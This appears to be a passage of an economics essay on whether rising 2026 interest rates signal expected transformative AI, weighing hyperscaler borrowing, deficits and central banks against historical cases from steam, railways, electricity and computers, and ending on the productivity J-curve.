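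| Governments borrow more | Long-term rates | Up | Steady, or up if investors fear inflation | Little change | Up where deficits are large |
| War and central-bank rises | Short-term rates | Little change | Up for the next few years | Little change | Up if they import energy |
| People expect AI to make them rich | Rates for the years when growth might take off | Little change | Little change | Down | Up if they expect a share of the gains |
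| **What happened in 2026** | Next ten years more than the following twenty | Up slightly by May | Steady | Unclear | Up |

### Borrowing by the hyperscalers

On 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a point, to 3.75–4%. The ten-year Treasury yield had just reached 5%, and a reporter asked the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, why it had risen. Warsh cited borrowing by hyperscalers, a stronger economy and the Iran war (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). He said that "the competition for capital is real" and that it partly explained the rise in yields. He did not mention the government's deficit.

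The hyperscalers borrowed about four times as much in 2025 as in an average year from 2020 to 2024, by either of two estimates. Roytburg cites $121 billion of US corporate bonds from five companies, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the earlier period. Robertson cites a figure of $108 billion from the data company LSEG. LSEG's figure may be lower because it counts fewer companies, since Robertson names only Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, or because it leaves out some types of debt.

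Hyperscalers have borrowed far more in 2026. LSEG counted almost $220 billion by mid-August. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) gives $160 billion for the first nine months, but covers only five companies' dollar debt. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Can the bond market digest AI hyperscaler supply?* reports that other currencies made up 33% of hyperscaler bonds in 2026, up from 14% the year before. At a 33% share, $160 billion in dollar debt implies about $240 billion in total, which is consistent with LSEG's mid-August count. Morgan Stanley's wider measure of AI-related debt had reached $236 billion by the end of May, and the bank expected nearly $570 billion for the year.

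The US government borrows much more than this, with a deficit of about $1.9 trillion for 2026. But hyperscalers sell unusually long bonds, which compete most directly with long-term Treasuries. The $160 billion had an average maturity of 16.5 years and equalled about a fifth of what the Treasury raised from 10-, 20- and 30-year securities in the same period.

Economists Leilei Lu and Fan Xia of AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, tested whether this borrowing moves Treasury yields. They studied 14 hyperscaler bond deals between January 2023 and October 2026. On announcement days, the ten-year yield rose 3.8 basis points more than on other days. Real yields rose 3.1 basis points more and the term premium 2.5, while expected inflation and expected short-term rates showed no significant change.

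This looks like the effect of companies borrowing to build. If the announcements had made investors expect much faster growth, expected short-term rates should have risen too. If the effects of all 14 deals had lasted, they would add up to about half a percentage point. But Lu and Xia cite research from the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that such effects are short-lived, and they caution that the sample is small.

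Lotfi Karoui of PIMCO thinks analysts have overstated the role of AI debt. The ten-year Treasury yield rose 51 basis points between 27 February, the last trading day before the Iran war, and 27 May. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, Karoui attributed 38 of those basis points to higher expected short-term rates and only 13 to the term premium. He found that heavy issuance had mainly affected the hyperscalers' own 30-year bonds, on which investors were demanding a larger spread over Treasuries.

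His figures stop in May, but yields rose again from late June. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* reports that investors' holdings of long Treasuries began to fall around then, while Treasury yields and the extra yield on hyperscaler bonds both rose. This suggests that investors wanted more compensation for holding any long bond. MSCI argues that the effect on Treasuries may now weaken, because investors are less likely to see higher-yielding hyperscaler bonds as a substitute for government debt.

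### Government deficits

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks attributes the rise in long-term real interest rates to the US government's deficit. He uses the fact that US borrowing from abroad must equal the amount by which the combined investment of households, companies and government exceeds their saving. During the technology boom of the early 2000s, non-financial companies went from net savers to net borrowers, and for a few years their borrowing matched the whole US deficit with the rest of the world. In the first quarter of 2026, they were still net savers, while the government borrowed heavily.

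This is good evidence that AI investment had not used up the country's savings by March. But most of the year's rise in yields came later, as did much of the hyperscalers' borrowing. The change in companies' net saving also matters. If they used to save $500 billion more than they invested and now save $300 billion more, they are still net savers, but other borrowers have $200 billion less to draw on.

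The deficit was already large in 2025, so deficits explain the 2026 rise only if investors became less willing to finance them. One possible reason is that Japanese investors, long reliable buyers of Treasuries, can now earn attractive yields at home, as TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* points out. It says that hyperscaler borrowing adds to the pressure on long-term yields, but that deficits are a larger cause.

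Worry about deficits should raise distant rates most, because the debt keeps growing. This explanation fits the period from 2023 to early 2026 better than the rise since February, because in the earlier period the 30-year yield rose and the ten-year yield did not. An expected AI take-off in the 2040s would have produced the same pattern, but Halperin himself attributed little or none of that earlier rise to AI.

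AI shares fell sharply in November, after the midterm elections, because investors feared tighter regulation and fewer data-centre permits. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) uses this fall as another test. It reports that two- and ten-year yields fell that week, but the forward rate for the ten years starting a decade later did not. Brooks concludes that deficits, not AI, are holding up distant rates.

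One of Brooks's readers objected that a fall in share prices doesn't cancel the companies' borrowing plans. The test would also miss a small chance of transformation within ten years, which would raise the ten-year yield but leave later forward rates almost unchanged. Distant rates responded differently the month before. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni 2026) reports that during a scare about AI companies on 15 October, the ten-year yield fell 9 basis points and the 30-year yield fell 10, despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports. Those falls imply that forward rates for years 11 to 30 dropped by about 10 basis points. Both episodes are hard to interpret, because frightened investors often sell shares and buy Treasuries, which lowers yields whatever they think about growth.

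### The war and central banks

Karoui's figures suggest that between February and May, investors mostly changed their minds about what the Federal Reserve would do. They were right that it would raise rates. In December the two-year yield was still almost a percentage point above the Fed's September range, so they expected more increases.

The war raised energy prices, which gave central banks a reason to tighten monetary policy. Steady long-term inflation expectations don't contradict this explanation, because investors who trust a central bank to control inflation will expect higher real rates instead of higher inflation. But the war doesn't easily explain why the 30-year real yield reached 3% in August. The Corner's *ECB and Fed adopt ‘dovish’ stance in Sintra* reports that oil and gas prices were back at their pre-war levels around the start of July, after an agreement between Iran and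 the US, although energy costs were a concern again by October.

The explanation from expected rate rises also overlaps with the explanation from AI. The Bank of Japan named AI-related demand as one reason for its recent rate increases, according to 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. When the Fed raised rates, Warsh cited strong productivity growth and investment as evidence of a strengthening economy. Some of the 38 basis points that Karoui attributes to expected rates may therefore come from AI spending.

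### Countries with little AI investment

In August, ten-year real yields in the UK and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade. Most AI investment is in the US, followed by Japan and the rest of Asia, so at first sight the high European yields are evidence against AI as the cause.

Europe has its own reasons for higher yields. Al Cattermole of Mirabaud, an asset manager, told Robertson that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more there than AI. FXStreet's *Euro rates may need to rise more to attract demand in 2026* (2026) reports the bank ING's estimate that investors would have to absorb a record €930 billion of euro government bonds in 2026, including around €380 billion from the European Central Bank (ECB) reducing its own holdings.

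But American AI companies also borrow in Europe. Bahceli's *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets* reports that by the end of May Alphabet was the fourth-largest borrower in a leading index of sterling corporate bonds and the seventh-largest in a similar euro index. European savers can also buy American bonds and shares. A worldwide rise in real rates is therefore compatible with every explanation in the table.

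### Higher expected growth

ING made one of the few attempts to measure how much of the rise is due to expected growth. Its strategists attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity growth and about 25% to corporate borrowing.

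If we apply these shares to the 1.1-point rise in the ten-year real yield, expected productivity accounts for:

1.1 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.15 percentage points

With γ = 1, the 0.15 points in ING's split would mean investors expected growth to be 0.15 points a year faster. They could also reflect a chance of at least 1.5% that transformative AI arrives within ten years. The split is a judgement by strategists, so the true figure could easily be two or three times as large, but even 0.45 points would be far less than an expectation of 30% growth would imply. ING also noted that the ten-year real yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom.

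Recent productivity figures gave investors little reason for more optimism. Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported in May that growth in output per hour had slowed to 0.8% in the first quarter. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026) cites his staff's estimate of a 25% probability that the US was in a period of high productivity growth. Investors may have been looking further ahead, but forecasters had already become more optimistic about long-run productivity by early 2026, before most of the rise in yields.

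A fall in household saving would be more direct evidence that people expect to be rich. Musalem says high AI share prices have helped raise consumer spending by making households wealthier. The original argument predicts this behaviour, but it probably occurs mainly among people who own many shares. They may also be spending gains they have already made, without expecting the whole economy to grow much faster.

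The evidence fits heavy borrowing and expected central-bank rate rises better than it fits a belief in transformative AI. AI has probably contributed, mostly because companies are borrowing and spending to build it. Investors might also have raised their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by a few percentage points, but the effect on yields can't be separated from that of the other causes.

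### Central bankers and the neutral rate

Central bankers disagree about how AI will affect the neutral rate. In February, Fed officials Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson suggested that productivity growth from AI could mean higher interest rates. This put them at odds with the Trump administration and Warsh, its nominee to lead the Fed, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026). Schmedders's *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (2026) reports that Warsh, before he became chair, had argued that AI could be a powerful force for lower inflation.

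Part of the disagreement is about timing. At the International Monetary Fund's October meetings in Bangkok, Warsh said AI investment was affecting demand before supply. Companies are buying chips and hiring builders now, and cheaper goods may come later. A central bank could therefore raise rates during construction and lower them afterwards without changing its view of the technology.

Musalem's analysis depends on how long faster productivity growth lasts. If it lasts, the neutral rate rises for the reasons Barr gave in his February speech. If productivity rises once and then returns to its old growth rate, lower costs may let the central bank cut rates. A lower labour share and greater inequality would reduce the neutral rate. Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, said the neutral rate could fall over time (Newsquawk, *Fed's Cook (voter) says neutral rate could fall over time*).

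Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, drew a similar distinction in *AI and monetary policy* (2026). If businesses adopt AI and its benefits then level off, the neutral rate should rise and later return to its starting level. If AI speeds up innovation itself, the neutral rate should stay higher. He also described a path like Caballero's, in which rates fall once capital is abundant. In Europe, the neutral rate could even fall during the build-out if investors move their money to the US and China while European firms pay to use foreign AI. Lane considered the net effect uncertain.

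PIMCO disputes that markets expect AI to raise the neutral rate. It uses the five-year real forward rate starting five years ahead as a rough measure of the neutral rate. That rate has risen by about one percentage point since January 2023, but it fell by a net total of about one point across the 43 days when major AI companies released new models. This resembles Andrews and Farboodi's result. PIMCO estimates that a lower term premium explains around half of the fall in long-term yields. But release days capture little of the news about AI investment, which companies usually announce on other days.

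Officials who think the neutral rate has already risen describe a fairly small change. In Bangkok, Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the South African Reserve Bank, said it was higher but that he couldn't tell by how much. Huw Pill, chief economist of the Bank of England, expected interest rates to be slightly higher on average. Bloomberg's economists have raised their estimate of the neutral real rate to about 2.6%, their chief economist, Tom Orlik, told the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. He attributed the pressure on rates to scarcer savings, military borrowing and AI investment, and did not mention households saving less because they expected AI to make them rich.

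## The order of events with steam, railways and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam raised British productivity most between 1850 and 1870. American factories began to use electric motors around 1883, but their productivity surged only after 1919. Steam and electricity are general-purpose technologies, which businesses across the economy use and which prompt many further inventions. Because the delays were so long, we can ask which economic indicators moved early, and whether interest rates led and wages lagged, as Halperin expects with AI.

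### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that Engels was broadly right about the decades before he wrote. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

Allen's explanation is that new technology made capital more profitable before Britain had much capital. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% in the mid-19th, while labour's share of income fell from about 60% to about 50%. The owners of capital invested part of their growing profits in more equipment. Once equipment had caught up with the technology, wages rose along with output.

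Historians disagree about how long workers waited, mainly because they disagree about what workers paid for food, rent and other goods. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites two more optimistic estimates for 1780 to 1840. Real wages rose by 46.5% in Gregory Clark's estimate and by 35% in Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's. Output per worker rose by 38% over the same period, according to newer figures, so either estimate would remove most of the pause.

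Allen had already replied to an earlier version of Clark's work. He thought some of Clark's price data were better than those in an earlier index by the historian Charles Feinstein, and some were worse. When he combined the best of both, the result was much closer to Feinstein's index than to Clark's. Even with Clark's figures, he found a pause, though a smaller one. Crafts doesn't prefer either of the optimistic estimates.

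Crafts keeps Allen's wage data but challenges his conclusion about the labour share. A weaver's pay can be measured by how much bread it buys or by how much cloth his employer must sell to cover it. British manufactured goods became much cheaper relative to the things workers bought, so a weaver's pay could buy only a little more in the shops even though his employer had to sell much more cloth to cover it.

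| Change in Britain, 1780–1840 | |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +38% |
| Pay, adjusted for the prices workers paid | +21% |
| Pay, adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced | +44% |

The labour share depends on the last of these, and on Crafts's figures it was 57% in 1780 and 59% in 1840. Capital's share grew from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landowners. Similarly, if AI makes software very cheap but doesn't lower rents, workers' living standards could stall while their share of income holds steady.

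Slow wage growth may also have been a better result than it looks. Britain's population grew by 1.1% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as before. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries that growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

### Steam came late

Steam engines can't have caused much of the pause, because few businesses used them. In 1830 they supplied only about 165,000 horsepower in the whole of Britain. The early low-pressure engines burned too much coal for most purposes, and high-pressure engines did not become general until the second half of the century. Crafts gives these estimates of how much steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker:

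| Period | Contribution of steam |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 points |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 points |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 points |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 points |

Real wages grew by about 1% a year between 1830 and 1860. Wage growth therefore lagged Watt's invention by 60 years or more, but it began before steam had its largest effect on productivity.

Average wages also don't show what happened in particular trades. Handloom weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, because machine spinning had made yarn plentiful while weaving still needed people. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 weavers' pay was back to 75 pence. This is much like the rise and collapse of wages in Korinek and Suh's model of AI, but within one trade.

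Britain still had 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, 15 years after their pay peaked, and 43,000 in 1850. Their pay fell before their numbers did, whereas among American wagon drivers the number of workers fell first. Pay and employment do not seem to fall in the same order in every trade that machines replace.

### British government bonds, war and usury laws

The consol, the main British government bond, paid interest indefinitely, so investors who expected faster growth at any time in the future should have demanded a higher yield on it. As modern economic growth became established, the yield rose from about 3.5% around 1770 to close to 6% in 1798, then fell to about 3% in 1844.

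War explains most of this. Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and the government borrowed enormous sums to pay for the war. From 1797 to 1821 the Bank of England also refused to exchange its notes for gold, which gave lenders a reason to worry about inflation. Yields fell after the war because the government needed to borrow less and prices were under control.

Even if investors had had perfect foresight, it would have been hard to detect in interest rates. On Crafts's figures, output per worker grew by 0.3% a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 0.9% a year between 1830 and 1860. If growth in consumption per person had risen by as much, the Ramsey rule with γ = 1 implies that real interest rates would have risen by 0.6 percentage points. Consol yields moved by about four times as much between 1770 and 1798.

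Private interest rates are even less useful. From 1714 the law forbade private lenders to charge more than 5% a year. Parliament began to relax this limit in 1833 and abolished it in 1854. A mill owner who expected to earn 15% on new machinery would want to borrow as much as he could at 5%, and so would his competitors, so banks had to turn some of them away. Demand for loans could therefore grow without raising the legal rate above 5%. Allen cites evidence that Hoare's, a London bank, rationed its loans in this way, and he considers interest rates too heavily regulated to show how much capital businesses wanted.

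The profit rate is the nearest substitute. Crafts finds a smaller rise than Allen does, but most of it came early. Profits rose from 9.8% of the capital stock in 1770 to 15.3% in 1800, while output per worker grew by only 14% and real wages by 9%. That would make the profit rate the first signal to move. But both historians calculate profits as what remains of national income after wages and rents, so an error in any of those estimates changes the result. Profits in this sense also include what owners earned by running their businesses, which is unrelated to the interest rate on a loan.

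### The railway mania

Britain had steam locomotives from 1804, but the first intercity railway to rely on them, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, did not open until 1830. Its success led others to build railways, and in the mid-1840s British investors rushed to buy railway shares. Share prices roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845.

A company needed an act of Parliament to build a line. In 1846 Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of track, much more than the whole network then in use. Investors usually paid a small deposit for their shares and promised the rest in instalments as construction went on, so many owed payments that fell due a year or two later, after the boom in share prices had ended. Most of the completed lines opened two to four years after authorisation.

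| Date | Railways | Bank of England's lending rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 1845 | Share prices peak | 2.5% |
| 1846 | Parliament authorises the most track | 3–3.5% |
| 1847 | Construction spending peaks | Rises from 3% to 8% |
| 1848 | Companies open the most track | Falls from 5% to 3% |

At its peak in 1847, railway construction took roughly 6% or 7% of national income. That is about twice the share of US GDP that Wachter and Wachter expect five technology companies to invest in 2027.

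Interest rates rose when companies spent the money, nearly two years after share prices had peaked. The Bank of England's rate reached 8% in October 1847, during a financial crisis, and was back at 3% thirteen months later. Railway spending was only part of the cause. Harvests had also failed in 1845 and 1846, and Britain paid for imported grain with gold, which drained the Bank's reserves.

Long-term rates moved much less. The consol yield averaged about 3.4% in 1847, less than half a percentage point higher than in 1844. Consols never mature, so their yield should have risen and stayed high if investors had expected railways to make everyone much richer for decades. The actual pattern fits a temporary shortage of money. It resembles the pattern in the US in 2026, when real rates for the next ten years rose more than those for the following twenty.

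By 1850 railway shares had lost almost two-thirds of their peak value. New lines competed with old ones, dividends fell, and it emerged that some companies had manipulated their accounts. Companies never built about a third of the track that Parliament had authorised. But the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to over 6,000 in 1850, and trains kept running on it after investors lost money. In Caballero's model of an AI boom, capital can likewise remain after investors become less optimistic.

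Share prices and acts of Parliament were thus good leading indicators of track construction. The boom in both also came before the years when steam, including steam railways, raised productivity most. The boom was a correct sign that railways would change the economy, but an investor who bought shares at the peak would have lost a lot of money.

The effect of railways on wages is harder to determine. Real wages rose by about 17% between 1840 and 1850 on Crafts's figures, much faster than output per worker. Railway construction employed many labourers, but in 1846 Parliament also repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive.

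### American railway shares

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show how share prices could rise and then crash even if investors were rational throughout, so a crash in railway shares need not mean that investors had been foolish.

In the model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will raise or lower productivity, or by how much. So people try it on a small scale and learn from the results. They adopt it across the economy only if the expected gain outweighs the cost of switching and the risk of being wrong.

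While a technology is experimental, its failure would hurt only the few firms involved and would matter little to investors who own many kinds of shares. Good results make investors expect higher profits, so the new firms' shares go up, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. If it then disappointed, every investor would be poorer at the same time. Investors want a higher return for bearing this risk, and they get it only if shares become cheaper. Eventually this effect outweighs the good news, and prices fall just as the technology is about to succeed.

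Pástor and Veronesi tested this on American railways before the Civil War. The network grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and in 1856 the first railway bridge crossed the Mississippi. They think it had become clear by about 1857 that railways would dominate transport.

| | Railway shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Price change, June 1853 to October 1857 | −58.3% | −33.9% |
| Price per dollar of yearly dividends, 1846 | $24.90 | $14.00 |
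| Price per dollar of yearly dividends, 1857 | $6.50 | $9.10 |

Pástor and Veronesi also measured how far railway shares tended to move when other shares moved by 1%. This figure rose from about 0.2% in 1850 to about 1.8% in 1856, as we'd expect if the fortunes of railways and the wider economy had become linked. The gain in productivity seems to have come afterwards. Output per American farm worker grew more in the 1860s than in any other decade of the century, according to research they cite.

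This is only one episode, and the data are poor. No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway shares. There was also a banking panic in October 1857, after embezzlement at a large financial company and the loss of a gold shipment at sea. A panic would make most shares fall together whatever people thought of railways. Pástor and Veronesi point out that share prices had begun to fall well before the panic. But they choose 1857 as the adoption date partly because the market data fit it, so the same data aren't independent evidence for that date.

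The model cannot show whether safe interest rates lead a new technology, because Pástor and Veronesi set the safe rate to zero for simplicity. They cite an account by the economist Frederic Mishkin in which interest rates rose some months before the panic. The gap between the yields of low- and high-quality corporate bonds was wider in 1857–59 than at any later time before the 1930s. Investors seem to have demanded more for bearing risk, which a safe bond yield would not reveal.

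On this theory, a crash in AI shares could happen even as AI succeeded, especially if other shares fell less and AI shares had begun to move more closely with the rest of the market. A crash would therefore not be good evidence that AI had failed.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt

Thomas Edison began to sell electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machines a year later (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). By 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, and only 3% of American homes had electric light. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes these figures from a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, who compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

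In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that ran the length of the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to every machine, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This made power cleaner and sometimes cheaper but changed little else. Next they divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. Factories could do without shafts only when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one section without stopping the others, and use light, single-storey buildings that didn't have to support heavy shafts.

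A firm needed a new factory to get these benefits, but most firms already had a working one. Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $80,000 a year to run. A new electric one costs $60,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year for the building and equipment. A firm that has to build anyway will choose electricity. But the owner of the old factory should keep it, because $80,000 is less than $90,000. He will rebuild only when the old factory wears out, or when the saving in running costs exceeds $30,000 a year.

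That saving grew after about 1914. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity prices fell substantially in real terms between 1914 and 1917, as large power stations replaced factories' own generators. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

For about three decades before 1919, manufacturers increased the output they got from a given amount of labour and capital by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 they increased it by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. According to Devine's figures, they produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work. Economists now call this pattern of a slow start followed by a surge the "productivity J-curve".

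Electricity may not have caused the whole surge in American productivity. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared manufacturing in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. David and Wright themselves think the American surge also depended on a strong investment climate and changes in the labour market.

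### Interest rates and share prices during electrification

*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) provides the best historical support for the interest-rate argument. It dates electrification from 1894, when electricity supplied about 1% of the power in the median manufacturing industry, to about 1929, when adoption levelled off. US real interest rates in that period were about three percentage points higher than between 1930 and 1970. They were similarly high in the computer era, which the paper dates from 1971.

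In the theories they were testing, people want to consume more when a new technology arrives, but output takes time to catch up, so interest rates rise or the country borrows from abroad. Chow and colleagues make a similar argument about AI.

But the comparison is with the decades *after* electrification, so it can't show that rates rose before the technology spread. Those later decades also included the Great Depression, the Second World War and several years in which the Federal Reserve held down government bond yields, so rates may have been unusually low after 1930 rather than high before.

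Growth also can't easily explain three points, because with γ = 1, expected growth would have to be three points higher. Yet productivity grew more slowly during electrification than in the decades just before it. Even in the 1920s, productivity in the whole private economy rose by only 22%, or 2% a year. The US also ran a trade surplus instead of borrowing from abroad as the theory suggests, partly because European countries needed money for their wars. Their borrowing could have raised American interest rates too.

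Share prices gave a confusing signal. Jovanovic and Rousseau found no sudden fall in the early 1890s, although some theories predict that existing companies will lose value when a revolutionary technology arrives, because new companies threaten them. Investors may have realised only gradually how useful electricity would be. Pástor and Veronesi quote figures from The Economist that put the peak of one boom in share valuations in 1901, after which prices fell by 70% in real terms by 1920. That boom came nearly two decades before productivity surged, and a second, which ended in the crash of 1929, came during the surge.

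New stock market listings may have been a better indicator. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that newly listed companies made up a much larger share of the market's value between 1895 and 1929 than in the decades that followed. They suggest that new companies could adopt electricity more easily because they had no old factories to protect.

### Wages rose before the productivity surge

Wages do not always lag productivity. The real hourly pay of American factory workers was already 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, whereas a lag would have delayed their gains until well into the 1920s. David and Wright attribute the rise mainly to a fall in immigration. More than a million Europeans arrived each year before 1914. The First World War stopped most of them from coming, and Congress then restricted immigration.

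Higher wages may even have helped to bring about the gains from electricity. In the factory example, a rise in pay adds more to the cost of running the old plant than the new one if the new one needs fewer workers, which can persuade an owner to rebuild. David and Wright see the labour market and electrification as two largely separate developments that reinforced each other in the 1920s. Wages would have been a misleading measure of the progress of electrification, because they rose for a reason that had little to do with the technology.

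Differences in pay between workers moved earlier. A new technology is often hard to use at first, which should raise skilled workers' pay relative to others'. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that this pay gap was wide in the early stages of electrification, between about 1890 and 1918, and then narrowed quickly until 1924. They suspect that it narrowed so much partly because public colleges were expanding. However, they had to combine several measures to cover the whole period, including the pay of clerks compared with factory workers and of people with a college education compared with those without.

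### How far the past can inform the AI case

British GDP grew by 1.2% a year between 1770 and 1800 and by 2.3% a year between 1830 and 1860, so annual growth rose by about one percentage point over 60 years during the Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI, as Chow and colleagues define it, would raise annual growth by about 28 percentage points.

If investors were sure of growth like that, interest rates would rise far more than consol yields ever did because of war or bad harvests. Bond yields didn't signal the Industrial Revolution, but this is weak evidence that they would miss a transformation investors fully expected. While investors are doubtful, however, the rise is small. A 10% chance of transformation adds at most 0.4 percentage points to a 30-year yield, about as much as the consol yield rose during the railway mania. The historical record is discouraging for changes of that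 size, because war, central banks and bad harvests easily hid them.

Interest rates can also lead a transformation only if investors expect it. Nobody in 1770 could have known that a century of growth lay ahead, whereas AI companies and their investors openly discuss the possibility of transformation. Bond markets therefore have a better chance of anticipating growth from AI than they had with steam.

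The comparison is weakest for wages. Steam and electricity left a great deal of essential work that only people could do, so workers became more valuable as capital accumulated. If AI could do all the work that growth depends on, as in Restrepo's model, wages would not recover this way. Engels' pause is a better guide to partial automation, though historians disagree about whether workers' share of income fell during it.

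There are also very few cases, and they overlap. British railways ran on steam, and we have to use the same wage data for both. Historians chose these technologies because they succeeded, which makes early signals look more reliable than they were. Airships also attracted experiments, but studies of which indicators lead an economic transformation leave them out. Without the failures, we can't tell how often investment or share prices boomed and no transformation followed.

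Delays could also be shorter with AI. A firm can adopt new software without a new building, though someone still has to build the data centres and power stations. The table is therefore a better guide to the order in which signals might appear than to the number of years between them.

| | Steam and factories, Britain | Railways, Britain | Railways, US | Electricity, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention or first use | 1769 | 1804, first line between cities 1830 | 1825, regular service from 1830 | 1882–83 |
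| Investment boom | Gradual, faster after 1830 | 1845–47 | 1850s | New companies from 1895, new factories in the 1920s |
| Share prices | Few factories had listed shares | Peaked in 1845, then fell by almost two-thirds | Fell by 58% in 1853–57 | Peaked in 1901 and 1929 |
| Interest rates | Followed war, and the law capped private rates | Short-term rates peaked in October 1847 | Rose some months before the 1857 panic | High throughout, compared with 1930–70 |
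| Productivity gain | Largest in 1850–70 | Part of steam's gain in 1850–70 | 1860s, on farms | 1919–29 |
| Wage gain | From about 1830 | 1840s, for several reasons | Unclear | By about 1920, mainly because immigration fell |
| What moved first | Profit rate, if the estimates are right | Share prices | Share prices, which were high compared with dividends in the 1840s | Listings of new companies |

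## The order of events with computers and the internet

In January 2000, investors could buy a ten-year US government bond that paid 4.3% a year above inflation. American productivity was then growing about twice as fast as it had in the two decades before 1995. Computers and the internet are the only earlier general-purpose technology that spread while governments were selling inflation-linked bonds. Their spread is therefore the closest test of whether real interest rates lead an economic transformation and wages lag it.

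### Twenty-five years of computers before the surge

American firms bought more and more computers from the 1970s on, but output per hour grew more slowly than before. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, output per hour rose by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 and by 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this combination of more computers and slower productivity growth the Solow paradox.

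Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations for the paradox. One is that computers made up only a small share of the country's capital. If income from computers is 1% of national income and the number of computers grows by 20% a year, they add only about 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth, which is easy to miss. If the share is 3%, they add 0.6 points. Bakos (1998), in *The Productivity Payoff of Computers*, reported that information technology accounted for 30% of new capital investment by 1998, according to some estimates.

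The productivity surge began around 1995, about 25 years after the first microprocessors, a somewhat shorter delay than factories had with electricity. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026) puts productivity growth at around 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, compared with around 1.5% in the slow periods before and after. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. But the US kept its gains. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) estimates that the boom left output per hour 14% above its earlier trend.

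Investment rose before productivity did. According to *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (Wolman, 2026), spending on equipment had been growing rapidly since 1993, and it grew by 10.5% in the year to early 1997. Spending on business buildings grew by 9.6% in the same year, up from an average of 2.7% a year over the previous four years.

### The productivity J-curve

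A firm that buys computers also has to train people, write software and reorganize its work. Statisticians count the workers who do this but have often missed what they produce, because the firm doesn't sell it.

The table shows a hypothetical firm with 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around its new computers. Each year of reorganisation raises every worker's productivity by 5% of its original level from the next year on. The table values reorganisation at the goods those ten workers could have made instead.

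| Year | Goods | Reorganisation | Measured growth in productivity | Growth if statisticians counted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 94.5 | 10.5 | +5% | +5% |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | +16% | +5% |

The firm never became less productive, but its measured productivity falls in year 1. The year 3 figures overstate the improvement because ten workers have gone back to making goods. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

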